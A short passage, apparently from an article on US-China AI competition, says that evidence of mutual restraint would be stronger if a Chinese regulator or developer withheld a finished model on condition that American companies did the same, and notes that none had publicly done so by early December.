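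The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese regulator or developer withheld a finished model and said it would keep doing so only as long as American companies did the same. None had publicly done so by early December.
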